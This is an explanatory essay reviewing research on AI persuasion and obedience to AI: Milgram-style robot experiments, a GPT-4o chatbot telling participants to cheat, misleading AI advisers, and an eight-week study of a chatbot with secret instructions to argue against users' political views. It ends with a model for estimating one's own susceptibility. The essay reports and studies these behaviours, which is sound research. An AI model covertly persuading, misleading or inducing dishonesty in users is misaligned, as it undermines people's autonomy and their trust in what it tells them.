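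The evidence for the second premise is mostly about behavior. People greatly overestimated how often they would refuse to give shocks, hand over a phone or answer an offensive question. Those experiments didn't ask anyone to predict how far an argument would shift their opinion. If Mercier is right that people are hard to fool, they may predict that more accurately.

Even if the premises hold, they don't establish that confidence is weak evidence of resistance. If everyone overestimated their resistance by the same amount, the people who felt most resistant would be the most resistant, and a confident person would have good reason to expect to resist better than others. The conclusion also requires that confident people be nearly as easy to sway as everyone else.

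For example, suppose an AI would sway half the members of a group, and that 80% of the people it would sway and 90% of the people it wouldn't say that it couldn't manipulate them. Someone who says this has a 53% chance of being right, barely higher than the 50% chance that a random member of the group wouldn't be swayed.

If people's denials that an AI could manipulate them carry little information, the best remaining guide is how often an AI sways similar people in a similar situation. In some situations it hardly ever does, so discounting a person's denial doesn't mean concluding that the AI could probably manipulate them.

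### What carries over from Milgram

Many of Milgram's participants objected to giving shocks but kept giving them. His experiments therefore show that an authority can get people to act against their own judgement, not that it can change their judgement. This is relevant to whether an AI could get an employee to send a customer a misleading message, but much less relevant to whether it could change the employee's vote.

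*Meta-Milgram* identified eight features of the experiments that affected how many people went to 450 volts, and some could also apply to a chatbot. They included how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and a program can repeat the same instruction indefinitely. They also included how directly the participant caused the harm and how close the victim was, and someone working at a computer may never see the person who suffers.

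In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants obeyed far less when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone than when he was in the room. A chatbot is more like the experimenter on the telephone, since it is never in the room. Its user can also close the window without offending anyone.

A chatbot could easily start by asking for a harmless favour and then ask for slightly more each time, but it is unclear how much the small steps contributed to obedience even in Milgram's experiments.

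### Taking orders from a machine

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński tested obedience to a robot in the same room in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023). The robot told 20 people to give electric shocks, and a professor told another 20 to do the same. The experiment used a shorter version of Milgram's procedure, which stops at 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

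The researchers concluded that it made no difference who gave the orders. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points. In the standard version of Grzyb and Dolinski's later experiment, 90% of people also went to 150 volts for a human experimenter, so most people may go that far whoever is in charge. The participants in the robot study may also have been obeying the university that put the robot in charge, rather than the robot.

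Robots have usually been less successful than humans at keeping people working on dull tasks. Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked people to change the extensions of computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. A human experimenter got 86% of people to obey, and a small humanoid robot got 46%. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap, with 75% obeying the human and 63% the robot. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, 60 civilians complied with a human coach for 21.5 minutes on average, but with robot coaches for less than 10.

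People may find it less awkward to disappoint a robot than a person. That would fit the idea that many of Milgram's participants continued partly to avoid a scene. If so, the shock experiment should have found a gap too, unless the experiment was too small to detect one.

Some AI systems without bodies have influenced what people do. In one experiment, 64.3% of people followed a costly and pointless rule set by ChatGPT, compared with 63.9% when a human had set it. An AI doesn't have to be likeable, either. Research described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) suggests that people may prefer a personable AI but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic.

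*When Humans Obey AI* comes closer to Milgram's question of whether people will do wrong on request. The researchers developed a ten-item questionnaire about whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and defer to it. They then had a GPT-4o chatbot act as the experimenter and tell participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. People who had scored higher behaved more dishonestly, so their self-descriptions had some predictive value. But high scorers also tended to have more of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and some of them might have cheated without being told to.

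### Apparent expertise

A chatbot can sound like an expert on almost anything, and people often can't tell when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser before answering again. Some got an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer in the early conversations.

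People became warier of an AI with a bad record when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. They accepted its answers 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an AI with a good record. Without that feedback, they accepted the answers of the AI with a bad record 48% of the time and those of the AI with a good record 38% of the time, so they had not learned to distrust the AI that kept misleading them. In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people followed the AI more often (83% against 65%).

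Even people who realised that the AI was often wrong did not know why. In the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that the AI was making honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

The questions were so hard that students in the first experiment got only 49% right on their own, when guessing would have got them 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who sounds informed. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people use AI on unfamiliar subjects than to how they would react if AI contradicted something they knew well.

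### How far AI moves opinions

The evidence that AI can change opinions is stronger than the evidence that it can command obedience. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and others tested 19 models in three experiments. Jones and colleagues put the typical shift in that study and similar work at around 10 percentage points. Of the eight strategies Hackenburg's team compared, telling the AI to provide information worked best, moving opinions 2.26 points further than simply telling it to persuade.

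*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with ordinary campaigning in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while others watched a campaign advertisement for the same policy. Another group talked to a chatbot that argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Everyone gave their opinion immediately afterwards.

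The chatbots persuaded more people than the advertisements did, but they also had more time to do it. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, whereas the advertisements lasted a minute at most. In the second experiment, newer models argued against each person's existing view. Their average effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models to use information gave no overall advantage this time, because it made some models more persuasive and others less.

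In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against stronger human opponents, including expert debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

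These figures measure persuasion, not manipulation, but participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

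### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers in all these experiments made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise naturally. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

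For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The table compares the results with those of the other experiments. For British policies, the figures are points on a 0-to-100 agreement scale. The other figures show how many more people per hundred took the side the AI or advertisement argued for.

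| What people experienced | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation about college fees for immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 (advertisement) |
| One conversation about the minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 (advertisement, estimated from an earlier study) |
| One conversation about a British policy | About 13 | 8.3 (debaters), 6.9 (canvassers) |
| One open conversation about basic income | 21 | Not tested |
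| Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income | 1 | Not tested |

The margin of error around the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was just large enough to detect, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and after five weeks they added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the subject never came up for 40% of the covert group.

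Rarity can't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If only those conversations mattered, their average effect can be found by dividing the overall effect by that share:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), five times as much as the covert conversations did. It also contained about four times as many words on the subject as a typical covert conversation. The covert effect may also have faded, adding to the gap, since it looked larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours. But the researchers did not randomise that timing, so those people may have differed in other ways.

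People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less keen to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would probably also drive away more users.

Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets and says it hasn't changed their politics is therefore probably right, but they could badly misjudge how much a 15-minute argument with it would sway them. The experiment tested only one topic and only deliberately restrained instructions, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also influence people on subjects they ask about more often, such as what to buy.

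### Estimating one's own susceptibility

People can roughly estimate their own susceptibility by starting from the average effect on similar people in a similar situation. Those people should also have a similar initial opinion, because in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, how far people initially disagreed with the AI was more strongly related to how much they changed their rankings than either of the two kinds of personalisation was.

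The next step is to adjust for how resistant the person feels. The size of the adjustment depends on r, the correlation between how resistant people say they are and how resistant they prove to be:

predicted resistance = r × self-rated resistance

Both kinds of resistance are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. People could take their self-ratings at face value if r were 1, and should ignore them if it were 0.

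Suppose a woman rates her resistance to persuasion two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people rate theirs. If we assume, for illustration, that the correlation between self-rated and actual resistance is 0.1, her predicted resistance is 0.2 standard deviations above average, which would make her more resistant than about 58% of people.

Turning this into an expected change of opinion takes one more assumption, about how much the AI's effect varies from person to person, which nobody can observe directly. If the average effect is 13 points and the standard deviation is 10, then

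expected effect on her = 13 − (r × 2 × 10)

| Assumed r | Predicted to be more resistant than | Expected change of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of people | 13 points |
| 0.1 | 58% | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 3 points |
| 1 | 98% | −7 points |

The negative figure in the last row means the AI would push her away from its position. With an r of 0.1, even her extreme confidence lowers the expected effect by only about 15%. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect differed roughly tenfold between covert mentions and an open argument, so how she uses the AI would matter far more than how resistant she feels.

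She could still be right that it wouldn't sway her, because 11 points is only the average for people who feel as she does. If effects follow a bell curve, about 13% of those people would not move towards the AI's position at all, compared with 10% of people with average confidence.

The studies covered here do not report a correlation between the claim "an AI could not manipulate me" and actual resistance, but some self-descriptions do seem to predict resistance. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, self-rated expertise was one of these. Jones and colleagues used a questionnaire that Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) had built from existing scales in *We will make you like our research*. The people who best resisted persuasion were those who said they enjoyed thinking hard, a trait called "need for cognition".

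Questions about habits of thought may predict resistance better than asking people directly whether they would resist. Jones and colleagues also gave their questionnaire after the conversations, when people had already seen how they themselves behaved. Similarly, the people in Vicente and Matute's experiments who knew roughly how much they had followed the AI were looking back at dozens of decisions, not predicting how they would respond to something new.

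To test the forecast, researchers could ask several thousand people how well they would resist an AI's arguments, then randomly assign them to a persuasive or neutral conversation. They would compare the AI's effect on people who had rated themselves as highly resistant with its effect on people who had not. This would show how many points resistance rises with each step of confidence, without requiring researchers to know r or the spread of individual effects. Under the example's assumptions, people one standard deviation above average in confidence would move only two points less than people one standard deviation below it.
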